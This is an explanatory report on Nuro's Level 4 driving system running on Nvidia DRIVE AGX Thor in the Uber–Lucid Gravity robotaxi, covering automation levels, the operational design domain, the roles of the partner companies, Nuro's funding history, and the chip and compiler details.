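# Nuro's Level 4 driving system on Nvidia DRIVE AGX Thor in the Uber robotaxi

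## What a Level 4 robotaxi system is, and who supplies this one

Nuro, a company in Mountain View, California, develops the Nuro Driver, a combination of software, sensors and a computer that drives a car with nobody at the wheel. Uber will offer a robotaxi that uses this system in its ride-hailing app. The car is Lucid's Gravity, an electric SUV, and the Nuro Driver runs on Nvidia's in-vehicle computer, DRIVE AGX Thor. Maxwell (2026), in *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*, reported that on 24 November 2026 the partners announced the start of testing with no safety operator in the vehicle on public roads in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. Employees will ride first, and the companies plan to open the service to the public in the first quarter of 2027.

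### What Level 4 means

"Level 4" comes from a scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) defines the levels by whether a person or the machine does each part of the work: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, and stepping in when something goes wrong.

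At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time and correct any mistake the system makes. Some hands-free systems are still Level 2 because the driver must keep watching the road.

At Level 3, the system also monitors the road under certain conditions, and the person must take over when prompted. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a feature for slow, dense traffic on a divided highway. When the traffic clears or a snowstorm starts, the car alerts the driver to resume driving. If the driver does not respond, the car may simply stop in its lane.

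A Level 4 system works without that standby driver. It does all the driving within stated conditions and reaches a safe stop without human help, so the driver's seat can be empty. A Level 3 car with an empty driver's seat would have nobody to hand over to. According to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a main purpose of the 2021 revision was to clarify the boundary between the two levels, which had caused confusion.

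A level describes the role that the designers gave the system, not how well the system performs it, though people often read the levels as grades of quality. In the standard's own example, a driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. By the same reasoning, a Level 4 system that drives badly is still a Level 4 system. Use of the standard is voluntary, and Nuro applies the label itself when it describes its vehicles as "designed to be SAE level 4". Only test results and crash records can show whether the car drives safely.

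The levels also apply to features rather than whole vehicles, because a feature may be switched off or unavailable, according to Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*. The Gravity robotaxi keeps its steering wheel and can be driven by hand, and when a person drives it that way, the driving is not Level 4.

The "stated conditions" are called the operational design domain, or ODD. They are the roads, speeds, weather, hours and places in which a driving system is designed to work. An ODD might be limited to freeway traffic jams, or to a single neighbourhood in good weather. According to Nuro's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), a manual for police and fire crews in Texas, the driverless Gravity keeps to surface streets with a posted limit of 45 mph or less. It can drive by day or night, on wet or dry roads, in light rain and in light to moderate fog, but its ODD excludes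 snow, ice, heavy rain and heavy fog. With a safety operator aboard, the car may also use highways, at up to 70 mph.

An ODD is a design limit, and a permit is a legal one. The two largely match here. The California permit that Electrek described also allows speeds up to 45 mph, day or night, for driverless tests in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties. But a regulator could allow less than a system can handle, or a company could choose not to use everything its permit allows.

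After a serious fault, or when conditions such as bad weather take it outside its ODD, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. Under Nuro's plan, duplicate components should let the car keep driving safely after any single fault, while a significant fault makes it switch on its hazard lights and stop. If it stops because of heavy rain, it waits until the rain eases or a remote operator takes control. The remaining risk depends largely on where the car stops, since a car stopped in a live traffic lane in thick fog is an obstacle.

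Safety operators and remote staff support the system. A safety operator is a trained person in the driver's seat who can take over during tests. GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) reports that the Houston tests still use them. SAE calls remote staff "remote assistants" if they give information or advice while the car keeps driving itself, and "remote drivers" if they steer it from a distance. Nuro's plan includes both. A remote assistant monitors the Gravity when it runs driverless, and if police ask for the car to be moved, a specialist may be able to drive it remotely. After a traffic stop, the car stays where it is until officers tell the specialist that it can go. This is consistent with Level 4, which requires the car to reach a safe stop on its own but allows people to help it afterwards.

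### One left turn, step by step

Suppose a driverless Gravity is waiting to turn left at a green light with no arrow. Cars are coming the other way at 45 mph. A van in the opposite turning lane blocks part of the view, and a pedestrian is walking towards the crosswalk on the street the Gravity will turn onto.

The system must first sense its surroundings. Cameras record colour images, so they are used to read traffic lights and signs. Radar measures the distance and speed of objects by bouncing radio waves off them, and it works well in rain and darkness. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light, which gives a three-dimensional outline of the scene. The joint release from Lucid (2026) describes all three, placed around the body and in a low roof module called the "halo" so that together they cover every direction.

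Using three kinds of sensor costs more than using cameras alone. Tilo Schwarz of Nuro told Juergen Dickmann, who interviewed him for the industry newsletter Driving Vision News, that the company's default is to keep all three unless it can prove that one adds nothing to safety in a particular ODD. He did not permanently rule out camera-only driving, but argued that a camera-only system might outperform an average human in many ways and still not be the best design for a car with no driver.

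Next the system has to locate the car and determine which lane it is in, where that lane leads, and which of several signals applies to it. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, more than the width of a lane, so driving systems commonly compare what the sensors detect with a stored map.

Then it recognises the other road users. Software groups the raw measurements into objects, assigns each a class such as car, cyclist or pedestrian, and follows each over time as a "track" with a position, a heading and a speed. The van is a car-sized object that is easy to classify, but a motorcycle could be hidden behind it. A careful system has to allow for one until its sensors show that the space is clear.

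Prediction comes next. The nearest oncoming car will probably go straight on, but it might slow down or turn. The pedestrian might cross or stop at the kerb. The system needs several possible futures for each, with an estimate of how likely each one is.

Now the planner can choose a path. At 45 mph a car covers about 20 metres every second. If the Gravity needs five seconds to clear the oncoming lanes, and the planner wants two seconds to spare, the nearest oncoming car must be at least 7 × 20 = 140 metres away when the turn begins. These are round numbers for illustration, not Nuro's settings. The sensors have to match the ODD because they must detect faster traffic from further away. Schwarz said Nuro first defines the ODD and its safety goals, then works out which sensors will meet them.

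Even when there is a gap in the traffic, the planner has to account for the crosswalk before the car moves. If the pedestrian steps out when the Gravity is halfway through the turn, the car has to stop with its rear across the oncoming lanes.

Nuro's system leaves the last job, steering and braking, to Lucid's car. According to Lucid's *Robotaxi Readiness* (2026), the driving system requests a rate of deceleration rather than setting brake pressure. The car then divides the braking between the electric motors, which recover energy as they slow the car, and the hydraulic brakes. If the Gravity is turning at 5 metres per second (about 11 mph) and the system requests 3 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, 25 ÷ 6, or a little over 4 metres. The car can stop in that distance only if the brakes can deliver the requested deceleration,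 so Lucid fits duplicate sensors that report how much braking force is available. Lucid also describes a braking path that keeps working after a component fails.

The system repeats all of this many times a second, so it can keep revising its decision to go. If a motorcycle appears from behind the van, the system updates the tracks, then the predictions, then the path.

One neural network (software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules) can learn several of the six steps together. An end-to-end model is a neural network that engineers train as a whole to turn sensor input into a driving path. A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. A model can be both, and the January 2026 release describes Nuro's as an "end-to-end AI foundation model" that works alongside "clear, verifiable safety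 logic".

Schwarz described Nuro's design more cautiously, calling it a hybrid that he preferred to "a purely end-to-end black box". He argued that end-to-end learning is useful because nobody can write a rule for every gesture a police officer might use to wave traffic through, so the model has to learn them from examples. But he did not want to rely on it entirely, because engineers need something to measure. If a black box pulls out in front of a motorcycle, they cannot easily tell whether it failed to detect the motorcycle or misjudged its speed. Nuro's system therefore still outputs objects, classes and tracks, which lets the company test each part and enforce safety limits. The release and the interview are compatible, but describing the system only as "end-to-end" would be misleading.

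### Who does what

Lucid builds the car and plans to install the sensors and other self-driving hardware on its assembly line in Arizona. The halo bolts onto the Gravity's existing roof-rack mounts, with no change to the body structure, according to Lucid's *Compromise Nothing* (2026). Nuro's software goes in later, when Uber commissions the vehicle.

Nuro supplies the driving system, which includes choosing the sensors, integrating the computer and writing the software. Schwarz described the connection to the car as compact, with steering, braking and acceleration commands going one way and status and safety signals coming back. A narrow connection makes it easier to move the system to another vehicle. It should also help after an incident, because engineers can check whether Nuro's system sent the brake command too late or Lucid's car applied the brakes too late. Nuro also leads the work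 on the safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the robotaxi is safe enough to run.

Nvidia supplies the Thor computer and the lowest layers of software on it, such as device drivers, which let other software use the hardware. According to Schwarz, Nuro developed everything above those layers. Nvidia's software does not drive this robotaxi, though readers could conclude otherwise from the January release, which describes Thor as part of DRIVE Hyperion, Nvidia's reference design that combines its in-vehicle computer with a set of sensors.

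Uber provides the riders and designed what they see in the cabin. Passengers can adjust the climate and music, contact support or ask the car to pull over, and a display shows what the car detects and its planned maneuvers. One of Lucid's pictures shows the message "Waiting for pedestrians" beside a planned turn. Such messages are useful because, as GeekRadar pointed out, a passenger in the back cannot ask a driver why the car has stopped, and may not be able to see the person in front of it.

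Lucid (2025) announced that "Uber or its third-party fleet partners" would own and operate the vehicles. Nuro says much the same on its website and adds that Uber has licensed the Nuro Driver. In these statements, neither company specifies how many cars Uber will own itself. Hertz (2026) announced that its affiliate Oro Mobility, one of the partners, will charge, clean, maintain and repair the robotaxis in the Bay Area and staff the depots. Hertz says Oro's general business includes owning fleets, but it did not list owning Uber's robotaxis among the services Oro will provide.

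Operating the robotaxis involves several jobs. Uber's app will match riders with cars, and Oro's staff will keep the cars ready. Nuro's system does the driving, and in the tests Nuro's remote staff also answer the emergency line for police and fire crews. The SAE standard allows several parties to share the work of checking a driverless vehicle and putting it into service.

These ownership plans apply to the future public service. Nuro's Texas manual lists Nuro, Inc. as the owner of the test vehicles, and an Uber spokesperson quoted in Transport Topics said the cars for public rides will be separate from the test fleet.

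## 2016 to 2025: From delivery robots to licensing

In 2016, Jiajun Zhu and Dave Ferguson left Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, and founded Nuro. Nuro says Zhu had led the project's perception team and Ferguson had built the teams for computer vision and for predicting what other road users would do. They set out to build a small electric vehicle to carry groceries and takeaway food with nobody inside.

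Driving is a simpler problem when the vehicle carries no passengers. Wessling (2024), in *Nuro to start licensing its autonomy platform to automotive OEMs*, quotes Andrew Clare, then Nuro's chief technology officer, as saying that the company did not have to care about the comfort of a pizza, only about the safety of people outside the vehicle. A delivery robot can brake hard without hurting anyone aboard. It also needs no seats, so it can be narrow and leave more room around cyclists and parked cars.

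Nuro showed its first delivery robot, the R1, in January 2018. It weighed about 1,500 pounds, was just over six feet tall and roughly half as wide as a sedan, and had space for 12 grocery bags. The supermarket chain Kroger became Nuro's first partner that June. Their trial in Scottsdale, Arizona, began in August with self-driving Toyota Priuses, and the R1 joined it in December.

The R2 followed in 2020, with no steering wheel or pedals and a top speed of 25 mph. A vehicle that slow has to avoid many of the main roads in an American suburb. In January 2022, Nuro unveiled the R3, which it designed to go faster. *Nuro*, a personal technical write-up, lists the R3 with a top speed of 45 mph, a payload of 500 pounds and an external airbag to protect pedestrians.

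Domino's planned to use Nuro for pizza deliveries in Houston, CVS tried prescription deliveries, and Nuro also worked with Walmart, FedEx and 7-Eleven. In September 2022, Uber signed a ten-year agreement with Nuro for food deliveries in California and Texas, so it was a Nuro customer well before the robotaxi.

### What the federal exemption waived

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires most new vehicles in the United States to meet a long list of safety standards. A "low-speed vehicle", which has a top speed between 20 and 25 mph and a loaded weight under 3,000 pounds, has to meet only Standard No. 500. NHTSA wrote the standard in 1998 for vehicles the size of golf carts, and it does not require a steering wheel or pedals. Nuro certified that the R1 met it in full.

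So Nuro did not need an exemption to run a vehicle without a driver. It asked for one because some of the equipment that Standard No. 500 does require made no sense on the R2. NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) waived three requirements:

- **Mirrors.** The driving system sees through cameras and other sensors, and a mirror that sticks out can hit a pedestrian.
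- **A standard windshield.** The glass protects occupants and lets a driver see out, but the R2 had neither occupants nor a driver. Nuro argued that heavy glass in a rigid frame would also get in the way of a soft, rounded front end.
- **The time limit on the rear-view image.** The image normally has to disappear soon after a car stops reversing, so that it does not distract the driver. Nuro's system uses its rear cameras while driving forwards too.

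Several safety groups objected that Nuro had said too little about how well the vehicle drove. The Center for Auto Safety argued that the standards assume a human operator, so Nuro should have to show that its system could match a human's senses and judgement. NHTSA disagreed because the law required it to compare an R2 without the three items to an otherwise identical R2 with them. Both would use the same driving system, so its driving ability did not affect the comparison. This was a reasonable reading of the statute, but it means that the exemption is not evidence that Nuro's software drove safely, even though Nuro still lists it among its main achievements.

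NHTSA attached conditions to the exemption. Nuro could build at most 2,500 exempt vehicles in any 12 months, or 5,000 over the two years to February 2022. It had to report crashes within 24 hours, and its reporting duties lasted for each vehicle's life. It also had to keep ownership of the vehicles. That fit Nuro's plan to run the service itself in partnership with shops, but it ruled out selling R2s to a retailer that would finance the fleet. NHTSA announced the decision with a statement from its acting administrator, James Owens, who is now Nuro's chief legal and policy officer.

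The federal exemption covered the vehicle's equipment, while California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave permission to test and operate in the state. The DMV issues separate permits for testing and for "deployment", which means offering a service to the public. Nuro says it received the DMV's first deployment permit. According to Engadget's *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads*, Nuro also obtained a permit for driverless deliveries with the R3. Cole reported for Nvidia in *Ready to Roll* that in the summer of 2024 the DMV allowed driverless tests in Los Altos, Menlo Park, Mountain View and Palo Alto, at any time of day and in light rain or moderate fog.

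### Why Nuro stopped expanding deliveries

By the end of 2021 Nuro had raised about $2.1 billion, including $940 million from SoftBank in 2019 and a $600 million round in 2021 that valued the company at $8.6 billion. It was developing the driving software, designing custom vehicles, running pilots with retailers and planning a $40 million factory and test track in Nevada, all at once. The Chinese carmaker BYD was to assemble Nuro's R3 in California, according to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Company Nuro Cuts Jobs, Stalls Commercialization*.

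In November 2022 Nuro laid off about 300 people, roughly 20% of its staff. In *Nuro Founder’s message to employees*, founders Zhu and Ferguson (2022) took the blame and said it had been a mistake to double the team in less than two years on the assumption that investors would stay generous. Nuro still had more than $1 billion, and they expected the cuts to make it last "well into 2025".

In the same email, Zhu and Ferguson wrote that Nuro's robots were driving more miles each week without a driver or a following car than they had in all of 2021. They gave neither mileage, and they did not say how many orders the robots delivered or what each delivery cost, so the comparison does not show whether Nuro was losing money on each order.

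Six months later Nuro cut another 340 jobs, about 30% of those left. Zhu and Ferguson (2023) wrote in *Nuro's New Approach* that commercial services cost money and took engineers' attention away from the driving software. Nuro would shrink its pilots and delay production of the R3 until the "unit economics" (the income and cost of each delivery) made sense. It would work on the software first and build up the service later, instead of doing both in parallel.

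Nuro has not published its cost per delivery, but a made-up example shows how much it depends on the number of orders. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and lasts five years, or about $55 a day. At 20 deliveries a day, the vehicle alone costs $2.75 per delivery. At five, it costs $11, which is more than many people would pay for a delivery. Charging, repairs, remote staff and the depot add to that. A small pilot has all of these costs but few orders to spread them over, while a large fleet needs a lot of capital before the company knows whether it will get enough orders.

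The founders wrote that the new plan would extend Nuro's runway, the time before its cash runs out, from about 1.5 years to nearly 3.5. Making the same cash last that long would require cutting average yearly spending by about 57%. Laying off 30% of the staff would probably not achieve that alone, so vehicles and pilots had to account for much of the saving. A runway of 1.5 years from May 2023 would end in late 2024, earlier than the November estimate of well into 2025, which suggests that the first round of cuts had fallen short.

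The 2023 plan did not mention licensing, and Zhu and Ferguson still described a local delivery service as their goal. Nuro changed what it was selling 16 months later. By April 2025 it had about 700 employees, half its peak, according to Claims Journal's *Self-Driving Startup Nuro Raises $106 Million at Lower Valuation* (2025). Nuro's chief operating officer, Andrew Chapin, said then that the company had no plans to expand production of the R3 but would keep the existing vehicles for commercial testing and research. Nuro continued its deliveries for Uber in Priuses.

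### What a licence includes

In September 2024 Nuro announced that it would license the Nuro Driver, which had previously been only for transporting goods, to carmakers and "mobility providers", such as ride-hailing companies. Nuro said customers could start licensing it that day for passenger cars as well as delivery vehicles.

Clare gave Wessling several reasons for the timing. When Nuro started, suitable sensors and computers were hard to buy. By 2024 carmakers were fitting lidar, radar and cameras to ordinary cars, and Nuro could build its fourth-generation hardware largely from parts already in mass production, along with Nvidia's Thor computer. Carmakers had also begun to design vehicles that could take a self-driving system. Nuro did not belong to a competitor, so a carmaker might be less hesitant to buy from it than from Cruise, which General Motors backed, or Waymo, which belongs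 to Google's parent company.

Nuro now sells the system in two versions. The commercial version, for robotaxis and delivery fleets, operates at Level 4 and comes with tools for monitoring and controlling vehicles remotely. The version for privately owned cars ranges from Level 2 to Level 4. At the lower end, with a driver supervising, it could steer along a highway from one ramp to the next, change lanes or park.

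The cheaper, lower levels of automation make commercial sense because a carmaker could sell a supervised feature years before it was ready to let the driver sleep. Clare said the carmakers Nuro was talking to were interested in Level 3 and in "L2 plus", an industry term for a more capable Level 2 system that is not in the SAE scale. Success at these levels would bring in money and perhaps driving data, but it would not prove that the system could do without a driver.

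Customers can also get Nuro's developer tools, which it launched as the Nuro AI Platform. It now offers a Nuro Toolkit with AI models, driving data and simulation software for improving and testing the system. This could suit a carmaker with engineers who want help with their own system rather than a finished one. Nuro's staff also help fit the system to a vehicle.

The price of Nuro's system is not public. Nuro advertises hardware "at a fraction of typical L4 costs" but gives no figure. It is a private company and does not publish its licensing revenue either, so outsiders cannot tell whether it charges per car, per mile or for engineering work, or whether the fees cover its costs.

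### Who carries the costs

Clare planned for a partner to finance, own and run the fleet day to day while Nuro concentrated on the driving system. This reversed the arrangement for the R2, which Nuro designed, owned and ran.

The difference is large at the scale Uber plans. Browning (2026), in *Nuro's bet on becoming the "Android" for autonomous vehicles*, reports plans for at least 35,000 of the Lucid robotaxis. If each cost $100,000, again an invented round number, the fleet would cost $3.5 billion, more than the roughly $2.5 billion Nuro has raised in its history. Chapin told Browning that building the vehicle, running the fleet and owning the customer app is "massively, massively capital intensive". Waymo buys its vehicles from carmakers but runs its own taxi service, and it announced a $16 billion funding round in *Accelerating our global growth* (2026).

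An operator's costs rise with each vehicle it adds, because it has to buy, charge, clean and repair every car. A licensor's biggest costs are engineers, computing and testing, and these are much the same whether customers run 100 cars or 10,000. If Nuro spent $300 million a year on them, that would come to $300,000 per car across 1,000 licensed cars, which no customer would pay, but about $8,600 per car across 35,000. Licensing saves Nuro from having to finance a fleet, but it only works if other companies put a very large number of cars on the road.

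Some of Nuro's costs still grow with the fleet, because driverless cars need remote staff and each new city or vehicle model needs testing. Nuro also still runs a development fleet of nearly 100 Gravitys. In exchange for passing on its other costs, Nuro gives up control of the fare to Uber, which also has the relationship with the passenger. Nuro earns what its contract with Uber provides.

### Funding in 2025 and 2026

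By April 2025, seven months after the licensing launch, Nuro had not announced a carmaker for a commercial launch. That month it still announced $106 million in funding from investors that included T. Rowe Price, Fidelity, Tiger Global, Greylock Partners and XN. Chapin told Claims Journal that the funding would give Nuro enough cash to operate into 2027, by which time he expected it to be starting to scale commercially.

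Nuro raised another $97 million in August, after the robotaxi agreement with Uber and Lucid. It listed Uber, Nvidia, Baillie Gifford, Icehouse Ventures, Kindred Ventures and Pledge Ventures as the investors. The full round totaled $203 million and valued Nuro at $6 billion. That was 30% below its 2021 valuation of $8.6 billion, according to PitchBook data cited in Reuters' *Self-driving vehicle startup Nuro valued at $6 billion* (2025). A Nuro spokesperson told Reuters that the fall reflected "broader market conditions". This is partly fair, since many start-ups from the 2021 boom were raising money at lower valuations, but Nuro had also halved its staff and given up expanding the business that investors funded in 2021.

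Uber needs working robotaxis and Nvidia sells the computer inside them, so both had reasons to invest beyond the value of the shares. Their participation is weaker evidence of Nuro's value than the April investment by T. Rowe Price and Fidelity, which had no such commercial interest in the project and invested at the same valuation.

Vimal (2026), in *Uber reportedly commits $500m to robotaxi startup Nuro*, reported in June that Uber's support had grown to nearly $500 million through direct investments and funding tied to milestones. Nuro may not have received all of it yet. The American Bazaar put Nuro's total funding at $2.3 billion in August 2025, and the company told Browning it was about $2.5 billion in September 2026. The increase of roughly $200 million is well short of Uber's reported total, even allowing for Uber's share of the 2025 round. The figures are rounded, and Nuro may not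 count milestone payments as money raised, but the gap suggests that a good part of Uber's support depends on results.

### Reliance on Uber

Licensing was probably Nuro's best option. The company could not afford the fleet it had planned, and its driving software was the part of the company that other businesses might pay for. Nuro has not yet shown that licensing can work with more than one major customer, though, and as of early December 2026 Uber appears to be the only company it has publicly named as a licensee for a robotaxi service.

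Nuro says it has put its system into 10 vehicle platforms. That figure counts types of vehicle rather than customers, so it makes the business look broader than it is. The count was already eight when Automotive Dive reported on the licensing launch in 2024, ranging from small delivery vehicles to semi-trucks and including one that Nuro kept confidential. The confidential one could be a future customer's, but Nuro has also automated vehicles of its own, including its robots and Priuses. In 2026 Nuro opened an office near Munich to work with European partners, according to AI Online, but the company did not name a new licensee.

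Kahn (2026), in *Waabi raises up to $1 billion and partners with Uber to deploy*, reported in January that Uber was also backing Waabi, a Toronto self-driving software company, with money tied to milestones and a plan for 25,000 robotaxis. Chapin told Browning that Uber wants to be a marketplace of different providers and that Nuro is happy to compete for its business. Lucid also has an alternative to Nuro, since its separate deal with the ride-hailing company Bolt, for at least 25,000 vehicles in Europe, is due to use Nvidia's Hyperion design.

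Chapin argues that few companies will ever reach safe Level 4 driving, so those that do will be in demand. If he is right, Uber and Nuro will need each other about equally, and carmakers without their own system will have few suppliers to choose from. If several suppliers succeed, Uber can bargain over price, and Nuro will have to cover its engineering costs from a smaller fee on each car.

He compared the Nuro Driver to Android, Google's phone software, but Nuro's position is harder. Google does not charge phone makers for Android's basic code and earns much of its money from search and apps. Nuro has no comparable second business, so it has to make its money from licensing. Putting Android on a new phone is also much easier than showing that a driverless car is safe in a new city.

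## 2024: The Nvidia DRIVE AGX Thor computer

Nuro can only license its system widely if the computer suits ordinary production cars. On 18 March 2024, six months before the licensing launch, Nuro announced that it would build the next Nuro Driver on Nvidia's DRIVE Thor, which Nvidia now calls DRIVE AGX Thor. Nuro (2024) said a main reason was that one central computer would handle sensor processing, the driving software and safety-critical functions. On the same day, Nvidia (2024) listed Nuro with six other companies that had adopted the chip.

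The computer carries out nearly every step of a manoeuvre such as the left turn described earlier, from processing sensor data to sending steering and braking requests to Lucid's car. This has to happen on board because a mobile connection can slow down or drop out mid-turn.

Many early self-driving prototypes used server hardware, which is bulky, uses a lot of power and is not built for heat and vibration. In February 2024, Arm, the British company that designs Thor's processor cores, announced a partnership with Nuro. Arm (2024) presented the partnership as part of a shift from server hardware to efficient automotive parts.

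### What is on the chip

Thor is a system-on-a-chip, a single piece of silicon that holds several kinds of processor and the circuits that connect them to memory and sensors. This design, also used in phones, saves space and power and lets the processors share data without sending it between separate computers. However, one fault can affect everything on the chip.

In 2016, Nvidia's DRIVE PX 2 needed two such chips and two separate graphics processors to perform 24 trillion operations per second. According to Nvidia's slides on the Thor developer kit (2025), one Thor can perform up to 1,000 trillion.

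Most of that speed comes from the graphics processing unit (GPU). Running a neural network mostly means multiplying big grids of numbers, and a GPU does many of the multiplications at once. Thor's GPU is based on Blackwell, a design Nvidia also uses in data-centre chips.

The central processor (CPU) has 14 Arm Neoverse V3AE cores. It suits code that makes one decision after another, such as scheduling tasks or checking a planned path against a rule. Nvidia described Thor as the first chip to use this Arm design, which combines data-centre speed with safety features for cars.

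Smaller units handle some tasks to free the GPU for other work. An optical flow accelerator measures how parts of an image move between frames, and an image signal processor turns raw camera readings into usable pictures at up to 3.5 billion pixels per second. An 8-megapixel camera running at 30 frames per second produces 240 million pixels per second, so the image signal processor could handle 14 such cameras.

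The developer kit adds 64 GB of memory, connections for up to 18 cameras, and Ethernet links that carry up to 76 gigabits of data per second, including data from lidar and radar. It also has four connections for CAN, the network most cars use to send messages between control units.

The robotaxi's computer may differ from the kit. Nuro says on its website that its fourth-generation hardware includes its own "compute/ECU modules" (an ECU is an electronic control unit), so it may have chosen different memory and connections. Nvidia rates even the in-vehicle kit only for 0 to 45°C, which would be a narrow range for a commercial car. The whole kit draws up to 350 watts. At that maximum, it would use 3.5 kilowatt-hours over a ten-hour shift, enough to drive an electric car roughly ten miles at three miles per kilowatt-hour.

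### How much faster Thor is than Orin

Thor replaced DRIVE Orin, which Nvidia's slides date to 2021. The table compares the two developer kits, using data from Nvidia's *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits* and its technical post introducing the Thor kit. INT8 means whole numbers stored in 8 bits, and FP4 means floating-point numbers stored in 4 bits.

| | DRIVE AGX Orin | DRIVE AGX Thor | Thor ÷ Orin |
|---|---|---|---|
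| INT8 operations per second | 254 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 3.9 |
| FP4 operations per second | Not listed | 2,000 trillion | – |
| CPU | 12 Arm Cortex-A78AE cores | 14 Arm Neoverse V3AE cores | 2.3 (Nvidia's estimate) |
| Memory | 32 GB | 64 GB | 2 |
| Memory bandwidth | 200 or 205 GB/s | 273 GB/s | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Image signal processor | 1.85 gigapixels/s | 3.5 gigapixels/s | 1.9 |
| Ethernet | 30 Gb/s | 76 Gb/s | 2.5 |

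The arithmetic figures are peaks, and they probably assume sparsity, which means that engineers have set half of a network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to zero in a fixed pattern. The GPU can then skip those multiplications and run up to twice as fast. Nvidia does not state this assumption in its DRIVE documents, but it does in its specifications for Jetson Thor, a closely related module for robots. It lists Jetson Thor at 2,070 trillion operations per second for sparse FP4, and 1,035 trillion for either dense FP4 or sparse INT8.

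The DRIVE figures match these so closely that they are almost certainly sparse too. For an ordinary dense network, Thor's peak would then be about 1,000 trillion operations per second in FP4 and 500 trillion in INT8. Nuro's announcement gave "up to 1,000 teraflops" without a number format, so it cannot be compared with other figures. A Nuro job advertisement mentions pruning, or removing weights a network can do without, but pruning does not always produce the pattern the GPU needs.

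### Low precision and memory bandwidth

Between Orin and Thor, peak INT8 arithmetic nearly quadrupled, but memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read and write its memory, grew by only about a third. Bandwidth matters for transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots and many recent driving models. A transformer relates the parts of its input to each other, such as a pedestrian's position to a crosswalk. Large transformers have billions of weights, far too many to store beside the arithmetic units, so the chip has to read them from memory each time the model runs.

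Suppose a model has one billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 2 GB, and reading them once at 273 GB/s takes at least 7.3 milliseconds. The minimum falls to 3.7 milliseconds at 8 bits and 1.8 at 4 bits. These differences are small if the model runs once per decision. But some transformers produce their output piece by piece, as a chatbot does with words, and read all the weights again for every piece. Reading the weights for twenty pieces would take at least 147 milliseconds at 16 bits and 37 at 4 bits.

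In that kind of work, the GPU spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Thor can do about 1,800 dense INT8 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but producing one piece of output takes only two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. In image processing, by contrast, the network applies the same weights to thousands of patches of a picture, so it does many more operations for each weight it reads.

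Nuro's speedup from Thor therefore depends on what limits its models. At the same precision, a model limited by memory bandwidth would run about 1.3 times as fast on Thor as on Orin, and a model limited by arithmetic would run up to 3.9 times as fast. Converting the bandwidth-limited model from 8 bits to 4 would halve the data it reads from memory, so it would run about 2.7 times as fast as the 8-bit version on Orin.

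Lower precision makes numbers less exact, because fewer bits can represent fewer values. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values, so a network that used one to store distances up to 256 metres could only record them in steps of a metre. With 4 bits the steps would be 16 metres, which is too coarse for judging a gap in traffic.

Engineers reduce the loss by giving each small block of numbers its own scale, so that one very large value does not force the small ones around it to round to zero. Nvidia's 4-bit format for Blackwell, NVFP4, works this way, and Nvidia says it loses very little accuracy. Even if the average loss is small, it could be larger in rare cases, such as a dark motorcycle at night, so a developer would have to test those cases separately.

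Good conversion can make networks run much faster. In an older example, Nvidia reported that its TensorRT software ran the robotaxi company Zoox's networks 2 to 6 times as fast as the TensorFlow framework with 32-bit numbers, and 9 to 19 times as fast with INT8.

### How FTL prepares Nuro's models

Engineers build and train neural networks in frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which are flexible but not the fastest way to run a finished model in a car. A compiler converts the model into a program for particular hardware. Nuro wrote its own compiler framework, called FTL for "Faster Than Light". Twelve days before the Thor announcement, Boubezari, Yu and colleagues (2024) explained in *FTL Model Compiler Framework* that no existing compiler could handle all of Nuro's models, since each supported only some operations.

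FTL combines several compilers. It takes a model in ONNX, a common format that both PyTorch and TensorFlow can export to, and converts it into its own internal description. It then goes through the network's layers in the order they run, adding them to a segment until it reaches one that a chosen compiler cannot handle. TensorRT might compile one segment and a different compiler the next. FTL then joins the compiled segments into a single program.

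When no compiler handles a layer well, Nuro's engineers can link in existing GPU code or write their own. For example, Nuro's previous compiler had poor support for scatter-reduce max, which groups values and keeps the largest in each group, so the engineers linked PyTorch's GPU code for it into the finished model.

FTL also lets engineers choose the precision for each part of a network. Boubezari and colleagues warned that outside compilers are "notorious" for making a model perform worse without an error message. If rounding is the cause, an engineer can isolate the affected part, keep it at 32 bits and leave the rest in a faster format.

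FTL can also reduce waiting by splitting a model across several GPUs, with one running the early layers and another the later ones. It can publish the most urgent outputs before the rest of the model has finished, so a process that only needs the positions of nearby objects could start work while the network is still calculating other outputs.

Moving one vision model to FTL cut its delay by 40%, and splitting a perception detector across GPUs cut its delay by about 27%. Nuro reported both results, which predate its planned tests on Thor. They are evidence that the compiler is useful, but they don't show how fast the robotaxi's models run. The 27% reduction also required more than one GPU, and each Thor has only one. An undated Nuro job advertisement still lists work on FTL and on deploying large language models.

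### What 100 milliseconds costs on the road

The car keeps moving while the computer works. At 45 mph, the highest speed limit on the roads in its driverless ODD, the Gravity covers 20.1 metres per second. If a pedestrian steps out and the brakes take effect 100 milliseconds later, the car travels 20.1 × 0.1, or about 2 metres, before it starts to slow. Braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, it then needs another 20.1² ÷ (2 × 6), or about 34 metres, to stop.

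Two metres out of 36 matter because a braking car sheds much of its speed near the end of its stopping distance. If it starts braking 2 metres late, it is still moving at √(2 × 6 × 2) = 4.9 metres per second, or 11 mph, at the point where it would otherwise have stopped, and would hit a pedestrian standing there.

The 100-millisecond delay is an example, not a measurement of Nuro's system. Cutting such a delay by 27% would shorten the car's stopping distance by about half a metre. Speeding up one detector by 27% would shorten it by less, because detection is only one step between the sensor and the brakes.

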